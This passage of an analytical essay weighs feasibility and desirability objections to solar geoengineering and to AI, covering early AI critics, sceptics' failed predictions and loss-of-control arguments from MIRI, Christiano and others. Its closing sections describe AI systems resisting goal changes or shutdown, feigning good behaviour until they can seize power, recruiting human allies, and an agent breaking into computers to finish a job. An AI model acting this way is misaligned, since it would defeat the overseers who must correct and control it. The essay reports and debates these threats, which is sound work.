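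Hulme (2026) presses this point harder in *Injecting particulates into the atmosphere isn't a magical fix*. He accepts that aerosols "may indeed discernibly lower the global temperature", perhaps by two or three tenths of a degree, but argues that this offers no guarantee of reducing any of the harms that matter, such as extreme weather and acidification. He is right about acidification, and rainfall is a serious worry. But it is easy to show that a benefit is not guaranteed, and heat is itself one of the harms. If average temperatures fell, heatwaves and melting ice would very likely become less severe in most places.

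### Too cheap to control

In January 2022, Biermann, Oomen and colleagues called in *Solar geoengineering* for governments to agree not to use the technology. They proposed banning deployment, outdoor experiments and patents, and ending public funding and international institutions' support. Around 400 scientists backed the proposal at first, and the campaign later counted almost 600 academic supporters.

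These critics mainly argue that no existing institution could fairly govern the use of aerosols to cool the planet. The poorest countries would have the most to lose from a mistake, so they would need a veto, but the countries able to build the aircraft would be unlikely to grant one. The UN General Assembly cannot enforce its decisions, and the Security Council cannot act against its own permanent members. This argument assumes that the aerosols would have an effect large enough for countries to fight over.

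Low cost strengthens Biermann and colleagues' argument. If cooling the planet costs a few billion dollars a year, a small group of countries could do it over everyone else's objections. SDI's critics complained about its expense, but a high price for geoengineering would have been some protection. Biermann and colleagues also quote Hulme as calling the method "undesirable, ungovernable, and unattainable". Hulme's preface has "unreliable" in place of "unattainable", and the change turns a warning about side effects into a feasibility objection that they do not need for their argument.

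How many countries could act alone is a factual question that researchers have since tried to answer. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, conclude that only the United States and China could deploy at scale over the objections of others. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) similarly reports a finding that rogue actors are unlikely to gain control of the planet's temperature. This makes a lone billionaire or a small state less of a worry, but two superpowers are enough to start a serious dispute. A small group of countries might also be able to deploy, according to modelling described in Resources' *Addressing Social Science Questions about Solar Radiation Modification*.

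David Keith, who co-wrote that study of who could deploy geoengineering, has long argued for research. After governments failed to agree on even a UN expert panel, Keith (2019) warned that refusing debate and research now might raise the risk of misuse later. He and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather also argue that people are already doing geoengineering, and doing it badly. The Climate Brink's *Revisiting the Geoengineering Question* explains that burning fossil fuels puts 75 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year into the lower atmosphere, which hides about half a degree of warming and causes millions of premature deaths. Smith and Wagner's programme would release about 1.5 million tonnes a year on average, and much higher up. This comparison makes acid rain and lung disease look like smaller objections, but it does not help settle who decides.

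Keith and Biermann both think that geoengineering could cool the planet and that a government might one day use it recklessly. They disagree about whether research makes reckless use more likely, by making the idea respectable, or less likely, by exposing the dangers in time.

### If the flights stop

If the flights stopped for good, the warming that the aerosols had offset would return within a decade or two, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere much longer than the aerosols do. Researchers call this *termination shock*.

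The size of the shock depends on how well the programme had been working. If the aerosols were offsetting 1°C of warming, its return over 10 to 20 years would add 0.5 to 1°C per decade, roughly three to six times the rate that Hulme gives for 1970 to 1998. If they were offsetting only 0.2°C, its return would add 0.1 to 0.2°C per decade, close to that earlier rate. Failed attempts therefore can't all be assigned the same value here, because a programme that fails after 50 successful years does far more harm than one that never takes effect.

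The objection is therefore hard to classify. Marie Cavitte, a co-author of Siegert's, puts it under "feasibility" in *We know enough to categorize Stratospheric Aerosol Injections as a dangerous distraction*. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep the planet cool for a century or more, since a war or an economic collapse could interrupt the flights. But Cavitte also writes that the method is "not effective, nor desirable". If the aerosols did not cool the planet, there would be no hidden warming to return when the flights stopped. The objection is consistent with "not effective" only if that phrase means that the method would leave other harms untouched, or that nobody could keep it going.

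Siegert and colleagues mention Parker and Irvine's claim that timely policies could avert termination shock. For example, several countries could keep spare aircraft. Because the droplets last a year or more, these countries would have some months to resume the flights, so a short interruption is much less worrying than a permanent halt. Such precautions would help little if the world became too poor or too divided to fly the planes.

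### Weaker efforts to cut emissions

If people expect geoengineering to be an easy fix, they may do less to cut emissions. Robock called this the oldest and most persistent argument against geoengineering. The harm comes from believing in the method, so it could happen even if nobody ever used it. It would be worst if the method was tried and failed, because the world would have neither the cuts nor the cooling. If the method worked, the cooling would make up for some of the lost cuts.

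Experiments with members of the public have not found the effect that critics fear. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) told some of more than 650 participants about aerosol injection, then gave everyone the chance to buy carbon offsets. Those who had been told about it bought more offsets than the rest, apparently because they saw it as a threat. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) had people play a game about preventing a climate disaster. Players in the role of citizens kept contributing even when a policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected citizens to contribute less and so avoided using it, which left everyone worse off.

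These results count against the simple version of the objection, in which ordinary people hear about aerosols and worry less about climate change. They are much weaker evidence about the people who worry Biermann and colleagues most, in energy companies and oil-dependent governments. An oil executive can cite the method as a reason for delay without believing in it. Hulme (2025), in *The false promises of polar geoengineering (research)*, thinks research cannot show in advance whether this kind of delay would become a significant problem. He may be right about governments, since there is no good experiment for testing how they would respond.

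The objection also gives critics a reason to argue publicly that aerosols will not work, since persuading people of this can reduce the danger that they will put too much faith in the technology. According to Cavitte, one of the six criteria that Siegert's group used was whether a proposal offered "false hope".

### Companies, public money and bans

Deployment is still some way off, but more people are now preparing for it. Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants to sell to governments (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). According to an earlier report in Prospect, it planned "controlled outdoor experiments". In May 2026, the company revealed what its particle is made of (Geoengineering News, 2026, *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*).

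British public agencies are paying for research too. UK Research and Innovation offered £11 million for modelling studies, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency has also announced funding. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) lists 45 research activities meant to settle whether anyone could ever use the method responsibly. In November, researchers, advocates and funders held a closed meeting in Iceland (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026).

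Some governments have moved to restrict geoengineering. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in January 2023, after the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide there without permission. Many US state legislatures considered bans or strict rules between 2024 and 2026, and Tennessee and Florida adopted bans, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). The European Commission's chief scientific advisers have recommended a moratorium on deployment across Europe. No treaty explicitly stops a country from cooling the planet in a way that harms its neighbours. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that governments and companies increasingly pursue the technology to gain a strategic edge, and that regulation is lagging.

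### Whether critics have gone back to feasibility

Some have, at least in part. The 42 authors of the 2025 polar assessment examined five proposals and concluded that they were "not feasible" as well as environmentally dangerous. Four of the five were not aerosol injection, and for several of those the feasibility objection is strong:

- Curtains on the Antarctic seabed would keep warm water away from the ice. But 22 per cent of the research cruises they reviewed could not reach the proposed area at all.
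- Pumps would thicken Arctic sea ice by spraying seawater on it. Covering a tenth of the Arctic Ocean would take 10 million pumps.
- Glass beads would make sea ice more reflective. They would take about 360 million tonnes a year, and one study found that they would warm the ice instead.

The case against aerosols was weaker. Siegert and colleagues wrote that injections would be completely ineffective in the polar winter, when there is no sunlight to reflect. Henry and Duffey (2025), in a commentary on the assessment, replied that in climate models the Arctic cools more in winter than in summer, probably because the ocean absorbs less heat in summer and so has less to release in winter. In one simulation with high emissions, aerosols released far to the south left Helsinki about 5°C colder than it would have been without them. Henry and Duffey also complained that the assessment had a section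 on negative consequences but none on benefits, such as preserving sea ice and permafrost. They work on aerosol injection and want more research into it, but their argument about polar winters is stronger than the assessment's, since some of their evidence comes from papers the assessment cites.

Many of the remaining feasibility objections to aerosols concern time and politics. Siegert and colleagues think a polar programme could in theory start by 2040 and a global one by about 2060, which is too late to keep warming below 1.5°C. They add that distrust between governments might make the method politically infeasible. These are fair points about what the world is likely to do, but an aerosol programme that starts late could still cool the planet.

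Engineers have raised newer doubts about the particles meant to replace sulphate. Hack, McNeill and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, found that solid mineral particles tend to clump together, which makes them reflect less sunlight, and that some of the candidate minerals are scarce. Wagner, a co-author, is not an opponent of geoengineering looking for more reasons to reject it. For sulphur dioxide, the engineering outlook has if anything improved. The stratosphere begins lower near the poles, and Henry and Duffey cite a 2025 study by Duffey and others that found existing aircraft could reach it there.

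It is hard to show that critics began to question feasibility because deployment looked nearer. Some had doubted the method's usefulness years earlier. In *Climate engineering reconsidered*, Barrett, Lenton and colleagues wrote that it "may not prove to be the game-changer that some imagine". The polar assessment also covered new proposals that do look impractical. Hulme, who has opposed the method in print since 2014, still conceded in February 2026 that it might lower the global temperature.

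## Claims that AI would not work, and what became of them

Unlike most critics of geoengineering, critics of AI have never agreed on what the technology can do. Among the earliest, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that some tasks were beyond computers, while Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that there were tasks computers should not be given even if they could do them.

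### Dreyfus and Weizenbaum

In the early 1960s AI researchers were writing programs that handled symbols according to explicit rules, and some were very optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. In *Alchemy and AI* (1965), Dreyfus replied that human skill depends mostly on know-how that nobody can write down as rules. People recognise a face, or see that a chess position is dangerous, without following a list of instructions. He concluded that rule-based programs would soon reach their limits.

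IBM's Deep Blue did not defeat the champion Garry Kasparov until 1997, 30 years later than Simon had predicted. Rule-based AI also ran into trouble, much as Dreyfus had expected, and in 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over". But he had won an argument only about rule-based programs, and his reasons for doubting them do not carry over to today's AI models, which learn from examples. Deep Blue also got round his argument, by searching enormous numbers of moves without anything like Kasparov's know-how.

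People also thought Dreyfus had claimed more than he did. In 1965 he said that no computer could *yet* play a decent game of chess. When a program called Mac Hack later beat him, his opponents were delighted, and he complained that he had never said a computer would not play chess.

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved with it. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his conclusion in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might sometimes get them right, but held that "they ought not be given such tasks". This objection would apply even to a more accurate computer, because he thought it would still decide on grounds that no human being should accept.

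Another of his arguments rested on a claim about feasibility. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his view that people ought not yet to give computers "tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody knew how to make a computer wise. This is also a claim about what people ought to do, but it would no longer apply if somebody made a computer wise.

He also mixed the two kinds of objection when discussing speech recognition. According to *And finally …*, lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, he gave it as an example of an application to avoid, partly because it might cost too much even for a large hospital and partly because people could use it to monitor telephone calls. Speech recognition is now cheap enough to put in every phone, which removes his first objection and makes the second more serious, because monitoring a million calls no longer takes thousands of listeners.

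John McCarthy, who later defended SDI's software, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and took its first main point to be that computers could not reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976) called this a misreading. Another set of slides, the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, supports him, describing him as attacking some uses of AI and not its possibility. The slides also summarise his story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed using landmines widely instead.

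### "Fake and sucks" or "real and dangerous"

In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in December 2024, the journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into a camp that holds that AI "is fake and sucks" and one that holds that it "is real and dangerous". Newton put himself in the second. The two camps seem to correspond to the feasibility and desirability objections.

Newton described the first camp as arguing that language models only predict text and so cannot become superintelligent, that making them bigger brings ever smaller gains, and that companies will therefore never recover what they have spent. He thought this gave people false comfort, which is close to Turing's complaint about heads in the sand. He pointed out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and that GPT-4 had correctly answered the prompts that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known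 sceptic, had used to expose the failings of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Marcus thought that newer models had probably been trained on his published examples and would still fail on slight variations of them. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he called the division into two camps a false dichotomy. He argued that a stupid AI can be dangerous because people can use it to make propaganda, and that a model that invents facts might be used to help aim weapons.

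Dave Karpf, an academic who writes about technology, explains what Newton left out. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he separates two ways a new technology can go wrong. It can work as intended but have unexpected results on a large scale, or institutions can come to depend on it despite its unfixed flaws. His example is ShotSpotter, a system of microphones meant to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 reporters asked whether a city should want that much surveillance, which is a desirability objection. By 2024 an audit had found that the system was wasting New York officers' time. Karpf adds that police had harassed people because of its errors.

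Karpf's second danger is harm from a failed attempt. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues had made the general case that debates over AI ethics and policy tend to assume that systems work, when many systems in use do not, and that these failures harm the people subjected to them. On this view, regulators should ask whether a product works before they ask whether it would be fair if it did.

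Other sceptics objected to Newton's division too. Karpf reports that Edward Ongweso Jr., in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots* (2024), thought it a glib account of what sceptics believe. Benjamin Riley, in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), sorted the sceptics into nine groups, one containing only Marcus. For each of the other eight, Riley asked whether its members think AI is fake or sucks. He answered "no" for seven and "kind of" for one, a group of journalists who expect AI to fail as digital collectibles did.

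Newton's critics were right that his two camps leave out the harm done by AI that doesn't work. But the first camp did exist. It included Riley's journalists and the sceptics whom the newsletter Understanding AI later described as considering AI practically useless. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* complained that Newton had misrepresented the sceptics, and then called AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream".

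Newton was also right that it matters which danger a critic has in mind. If ShotSpotter became accurate, it would stop sending police to the wrong places, but the objection to constant surveillance would remain and might become stronger.

Marcus had partly allowed for the possibility that AI would improve. In his reply to Newton, he said he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". If there was even a 5 per cent chance that he was wrong, he wrote, governments should start preparing at once. Someone who thinks *p* is low but *W* might be terrible ought to reason this way, because if *W* is −1,000, a 5 per cent chance of it still contributes −50 to the expected value.

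### How the predictions turned out

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Much of the evidence for the table below comes from that review. The table includes claims by sceptics and by forecasters with no particular objection to AI.

| Claim | Who made it, and when | The position by late 2026 |
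|---|---|---|
| AI will not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054 | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Wrong by about 28 years |
| Nobody has robustly solved language models' trouble with mathematics, cause and effect, physical objects or psychology | Marcus, December 2024 | Out of date for mathematics, harder to judge for the rest |
| Returns from language models are diminishing now or will be very soon | Marcus, December 2024 | Wrong about progress overall |
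| AI cannot actually replace your radiologist | Karpf, December 2024 | Open, though the best-known forecast of replacement has failed |
| AI will not have large effects on GDP or employment by now | Most forecasters, 2025 | Right |
| Nobody can guarantee that a given system will be honest or harmless | Marcus, December 2024 | Still true |

The predictions that failed were about what the technology of the time could do. Earlier experience with SDI's software suggests that such objections go out of date fastest. The claim about guarantees has held up better. A developer can make a model much more honest but still cannot promise that it will be honest in every situation, because most situations have not been tested.

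Marcus has a partial defence on diminishing returns. He argued that more data and computing power would not be enough, and he had told Newton that generative AI might improve if developers added other things. Todd lists four sources of progress: *pretraining*, in which a model learns from huge quantities of text; rewarding the model for succeeding at tasks; letting it reason for longer before it answers; and giving it software that lets it act as an agent. The last three go beyond building a bigger model. But according to Todd, all four have kept working, including pretraining.

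AI improved at mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. FrontierMath is a test of very hard problems whose answers the testers know. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on it by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. Models scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas, and had given only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who foresaw this kind of progress, but Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

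AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the night before the announcement asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. The hypothesis says that certain numbers, the zeros of a particular function, all lie on one line. AI had already proved that they all lie within 3/8 of that line, while mathematicians had long known only that they lie within 1/2.

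Todd gives one reason people were so slow to foresee this. Test scores often grow exponentially, so a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Someone who sees the first rise as a gain of two points will expect a score of 10 to rise only to 12.

By Todd's scoring, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Most of the forecasters he scored were not campaigning against AI, and Todd himself expected rapid progress. The sceptics' mistakes about mathematics are not good evidence that they believed what they wanted to believe, because people with no such motive made the same mistakes.

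Some confident predictions of success failed too. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks 12 of the loudest public forecasts. By August it had settled five, and only one was correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included forecasts that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf is right that it is good nobody followed this advice.

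The Ledger and Todd do not contradict each other. The loudest forecasts tend to be extreme, and the Ledger's failures came from people who expected too much too soon, whereas Todd mostly scored surveys and panels. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario describing a very fast route to superintelligence, falls in between. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. At the revised rate, developments that the scenario fits into a year take 16 months. A sceptic could fairly say that the scenario was too fast, but a delay of four months per year is a weak objection to it.

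### From "it can't do it" to "it isn't worth much"

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 372 papers of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, conceded that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them. One contains a faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the improvement is far too small to matter to an engineer. He argued that the lack of direct uses was no reason to dismiss the work, because people tend to find uses for new mathematical ideas once they understand them.

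The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". This complaint would apply even if every proof were correct. Many people on social media mocked the statement, and Aaronson stressed that the group did not speak for mathematicians in general.

The mathematician David Bessis had raised a better version of the worry in April, in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). It opens with the late Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is understanding, and not theorems by themselves. Bessis describes announcing a theorem on the last slide of a talk without writing out the proof, and realising later that this had removed anyone else's incentive to write it out. If one slide can do that, a company that announces hundreds of theorems might leave a lot of mathematics proved but not understood.

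If the aim is to prove theorems, AI has succeeded and Bessis is worried about the consequences, but AI may be failing if the aim is understanding. Critics were already treating understanding as the aim before machines succeeded at proving theorems, since Thurston died in 2012 and Bessis was writing months before the largest results.

Arguments over software have changed in the same way, and are now less about whether AI can write code than about what the code is worth. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the code was usable, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done, because developers ordered to double their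 output can raise the count by splitting their work into smaller changes.

In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, developers were doing 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much per release. Some of the extra work may have gone into better products, but then one would expect more people to download them.

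These results support a claim closer to what Hirschman called futility, that a technology can do what its makers say and still change less than they hope. They do not show that AI cannot program. Someone has to review the code, test it and decide what is worth building, and those steps have not sped up as much. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a similar point in early 2025 about AI tools that write research reports. The journalist Max Read quotes him as saying that people were impressed by the format and underestimated "the difficulty of fact-checking 10-page papers".

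Ease of checking may also explain why AI made progress in mathematics first. A model can try millions of steps and keep the ones that the proof checker Lean accepts, but nobody has a similar tool for checking a legal strategy or a business plan. The objection about value therefore depends partly on the current state of the art, and better tools for checking would weaken it.

Whether "it adds little value" is a feasibility objection depends on what developers promised. According to documents that Read cites from The Information, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in total profits for its early investors. By that definition, a model that could prove every known theorem would still not count as AGI if nobody could make money from it.

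Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they reached $100 billion by July. The claim that the products would never be good enough to pay for was therefore wrong, but revenue alone does not show that the companies will recover what they have spent.

### What became of the critics

Marcus has restated his feasibility objection several times. In 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In 2023 he wrote that the generative AI field, at its valuations then, "could come to a fairly swift end", and in 2024 that it would soon flame out. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, October 2026), he allowed that OpenAI's new system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or else a clever trick that worked only in mathematics. He complained that outsiders could not tell which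 it was because OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or how often it failed. The complaint was fair, and his position was much more open than before.

His latest statement came two days after the Riemann announcement. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but made three objections to the way people were interpreting it:

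- Claude did not do it alone. Alpöge, a very talented mathematician, guided it over a period of months.
- The method relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of existing mathematics, and other fields have nothing comparable.
- AI remains untrustworthy for many purposes and "is still not profitable enough to warrant the massive investments".

The first point is true of this proof, but it describes the state of the art in one month of 2026, and critics may not be able to rely on it for long. The second is more substantial. Marcus had predicted in 2024 that AI would improve more in fields where computers can check the answers. He reminded readers of that prediction but did not mention that he had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

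He also compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory, a feat of brute force that led to little else. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude was already writing software and answering questions for millions of people before it helped with the Riemann hypothesis.

Marcus still raises the feasibility objection, but he has shifted it from what the models can do to how widely, reliably and profitably they can do it. He was already calling for regulation and a global treaty in 2024, when he still expected progress to slow, so his warnings about the dangers of AI were not a response to the first objection failing.

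The linguist Emily Bender is harder to classify, because her best-known phrase concerns what language models are. In 2021 she, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together from statistical patterns without understanding what the words mean. Aaronson's title makes fun of the phrase. The Riemann proof does not settle whether Claude understands anything, but it shows that if Claude lacks understanding, a model can do very advanced mathematics without it. Anyone who inferred from the phrase that models would never manage such work was mistaken.

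Bender's main objections did not depend on that inference. The 2021 paper was about the dangers of large models, including their environmental harm and the prejudices they pick up from their training text. Riley wrote in 2024 that her group of sceptics see the power of AI and of the companies promoting it as significant and dangerous. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is largely a marketing term, and that employers and governments use the hype to replace people's work with something worse. That argument is much weaker if the replacements become as good as the people, but complaints about who gains the money and the power still apply.

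Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had less to retract. They became known for their writing under the title *AI Snake Oil*, in which they warned in particular about software sold as able to predict people's futures, such as who will commit a crime. They never held that all AI was useless, and Riley describes their school as people who like AI and want everyone else to calm down about it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, and will change the economy over decades because organisations are slow to reorganise their work around a new tool.

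Their objection is about the speed of AI's effects, so the mathematics results are little evidence against it. Proving a theorem does not change a hospital's procedures, for example. AI had not had large effects on employment or GDP by October 2026. They would expect this, but so would many people who think that AI will transform the economy in 2030. If AI changed most jobs within a few years, that would be strong evidence against their forecast.

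Read, who calls himself an AI sceptic, dropped a claim in early 2025, when he wrote that it had become "much harder to make the case that A.I. products are categorically useless", because their answers had become more reliable and he was finding uses for them himself. He hoped that as more people used AI, they would learn its particular weaknesses and stop thinking of it as unstoppable. He still objected to the term AGI, which he thought was too vague for anyone to say what the arrival of AGI would mean.

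## Objections to AI that does work

People who say that an AI system works may mean that it is capable, so that it can write the program or prove the theorem, or that it does what people intend, including stopping when they tell it to. These two meanings hardly differ for a kettle, but an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers to finish a job has shown great ability while doing something nobody wanted.

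Proofs and test scores are mostly evidence of capability. People who fear losing control of AI accept that evidence, and doubt that anyone will be able to make very capable systems do what people intend. Their desirability objection to superintelligence therefore contains a feasibility claim about control, and the formula for the value of an attempt needs an extra term to show it. Let *c* be the chance that developers build superintelligence, *q* the chance that people can control it if they do, *W* its value under control, *L* its value out of control, and *F* the value of failing to build it. The attempt is worth

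*c*[*qW* + (1 − *q*)*L*] + (1 − *c*)*F*

Suppose *W* is +100, *L* is −1,000 and *F* is zero. With an even chance of control, superintelligence is worth −450. The attempt is worth −45 if developers have a 10 per cent chance of building it, and −225 if they have a 50 per cent chance. With these values, the attempt breaks even when people are about 91 per cent sure of control.

Better models raise *c*, which makes the objection more urgent, but it becomes stronger only if we learn something that lowers *q* or makes one of the outcomes look worse.

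### The argument that people would lose control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) and MIRI's *The Problem* set out the argument, which has four main steps:

1. Developers do not design a model's behaviour piece by piece. They start with billions of random numbers and adjust them automatically until the outputs score well. Nobody can tell from the finished numbers what the model will do in a new situation.
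2. Training rewards behaviour, so it may not produce the goal the developers had in mind. Evolution favoured people who found energy-rich food, but what it produced was people who like sweetness, and they went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them.
3. A system that can finish long, difficult tasks has to keep going when something gets in its way. People who try to change its goal or switch it off are in its way too.
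4. More resources and more control help with almost any goal, and a superintelligence would be better than people at getting both.

An advanced AI could harm people without malice, just as people destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act aggressively and soon.

According to MIRI, a superintelligence could be dangerous because of "the same machinery that makes it work at all". Developers cannot remove the system's persistence without removing much of what customers pay for. They could bury the system underground with no network connection, but then it would be useless.

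MIRI's researchers expect that a safe method of controlling advanced AI exists in principle, but that finding it might take several generations. This part of their case depends on the state of the art, so research could overturn it. But MIRI also raises the two objections to SDI's software that lasted best: the opponent adapts, and there is no realistic test. Here the opponent would be the AI itself. Tests would be unrealistic because a system with no chance of seizing power is in a different position from one that has the chance, and an obvious strategy is to behave well until then.

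*Why ASI alignment is hard*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can't specify exactly what they want, build exactly what they specify, or know exactly what they have built. Each of these points is much weaker if a system that is nearly right would be safe enough.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training models from human ratings, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He put the odds over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

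In an interview that month (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers went at full speed. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a chance well over 30 per cent that people would lose control of a superintelligence built at full speed. He thought no single current approach offered better than even odds of control.

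Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. So Christiano's view has changed largely in its urgency.

Other researchers' figures vary widely. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. These figures show that some well-informed people are very worried, but they are not measurements, because nobody can check them against a record of past takeovers.

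### How others reply

Developers usually answer that they will learn as they go. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes releasing systems step by step, studying what goes wrong, and looking for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. OpenAI's Jason Kwon went further in 2024, telling a forum in Seoul that more capable systems become "in a lot of ways more controllable too" (Bernama, 2024). A model that understands instructions better is indeed easier to direct.

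MIRI answers that people can learn from mistakes only if they survive them, so at some point developers would have to get it right on the first critical try. This matters more the faster AI progresses. Developers could study many intermediate systems over ten years but hardly any over a few weeks. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier complains of "premises that aren't fully explained", and a reader who expects slow progress does need a fuller explanation of why so much would depend on one attempt.

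The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the problem may have a technical solution. *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) outlines one in which developers get a model to behave well where mistakes are harmless, check that it is not pretending, and learn how reliably the good behaviour carries over to dangerous situations. Developers would still have to face a dangerous situation for the first time, but they would have some evidence of how the model would behave.

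Others doubt the last step, from superintelligence to extinction. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, accepts that superintelligence is possible but argues that hauling materials around the world takes a long time and that nobody could prepare a global attack unnoticed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with AI to a game against a chess program, which we know we would lose even though we can't predict its moves. Kaveh, a physicist, replies that the physical world is not like a chessboard. This is a good answer to scenarios in which robots replace human industry by 2030, but a weaker one to Christiano, whose takeover scenario does not require anyone to die. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each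 other.

Mechanize, a company that is trying to automate work and so has an interest in the answer, calls such stories unfalsifiable in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The complaint has some force, because if bad behaviour confirms the theory and good behaviour is what a deceptive system would show, no behaviour can count against it. But for the same reason, developers can't use good behaviour to prove that they have control. Better tools for examining what happens inside a model would help both sides settle the matter.

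Some critics suspect that talk of an AI apocalypse is a sales pitch. Wennerberg quotes the technology writer Paris Marx, who calls it a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products. That is hard to reconcile with Christiano's view of the laboratories' work on better algorithms. "I think they should stop that right now", he said, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

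### What AI agents did in 2026

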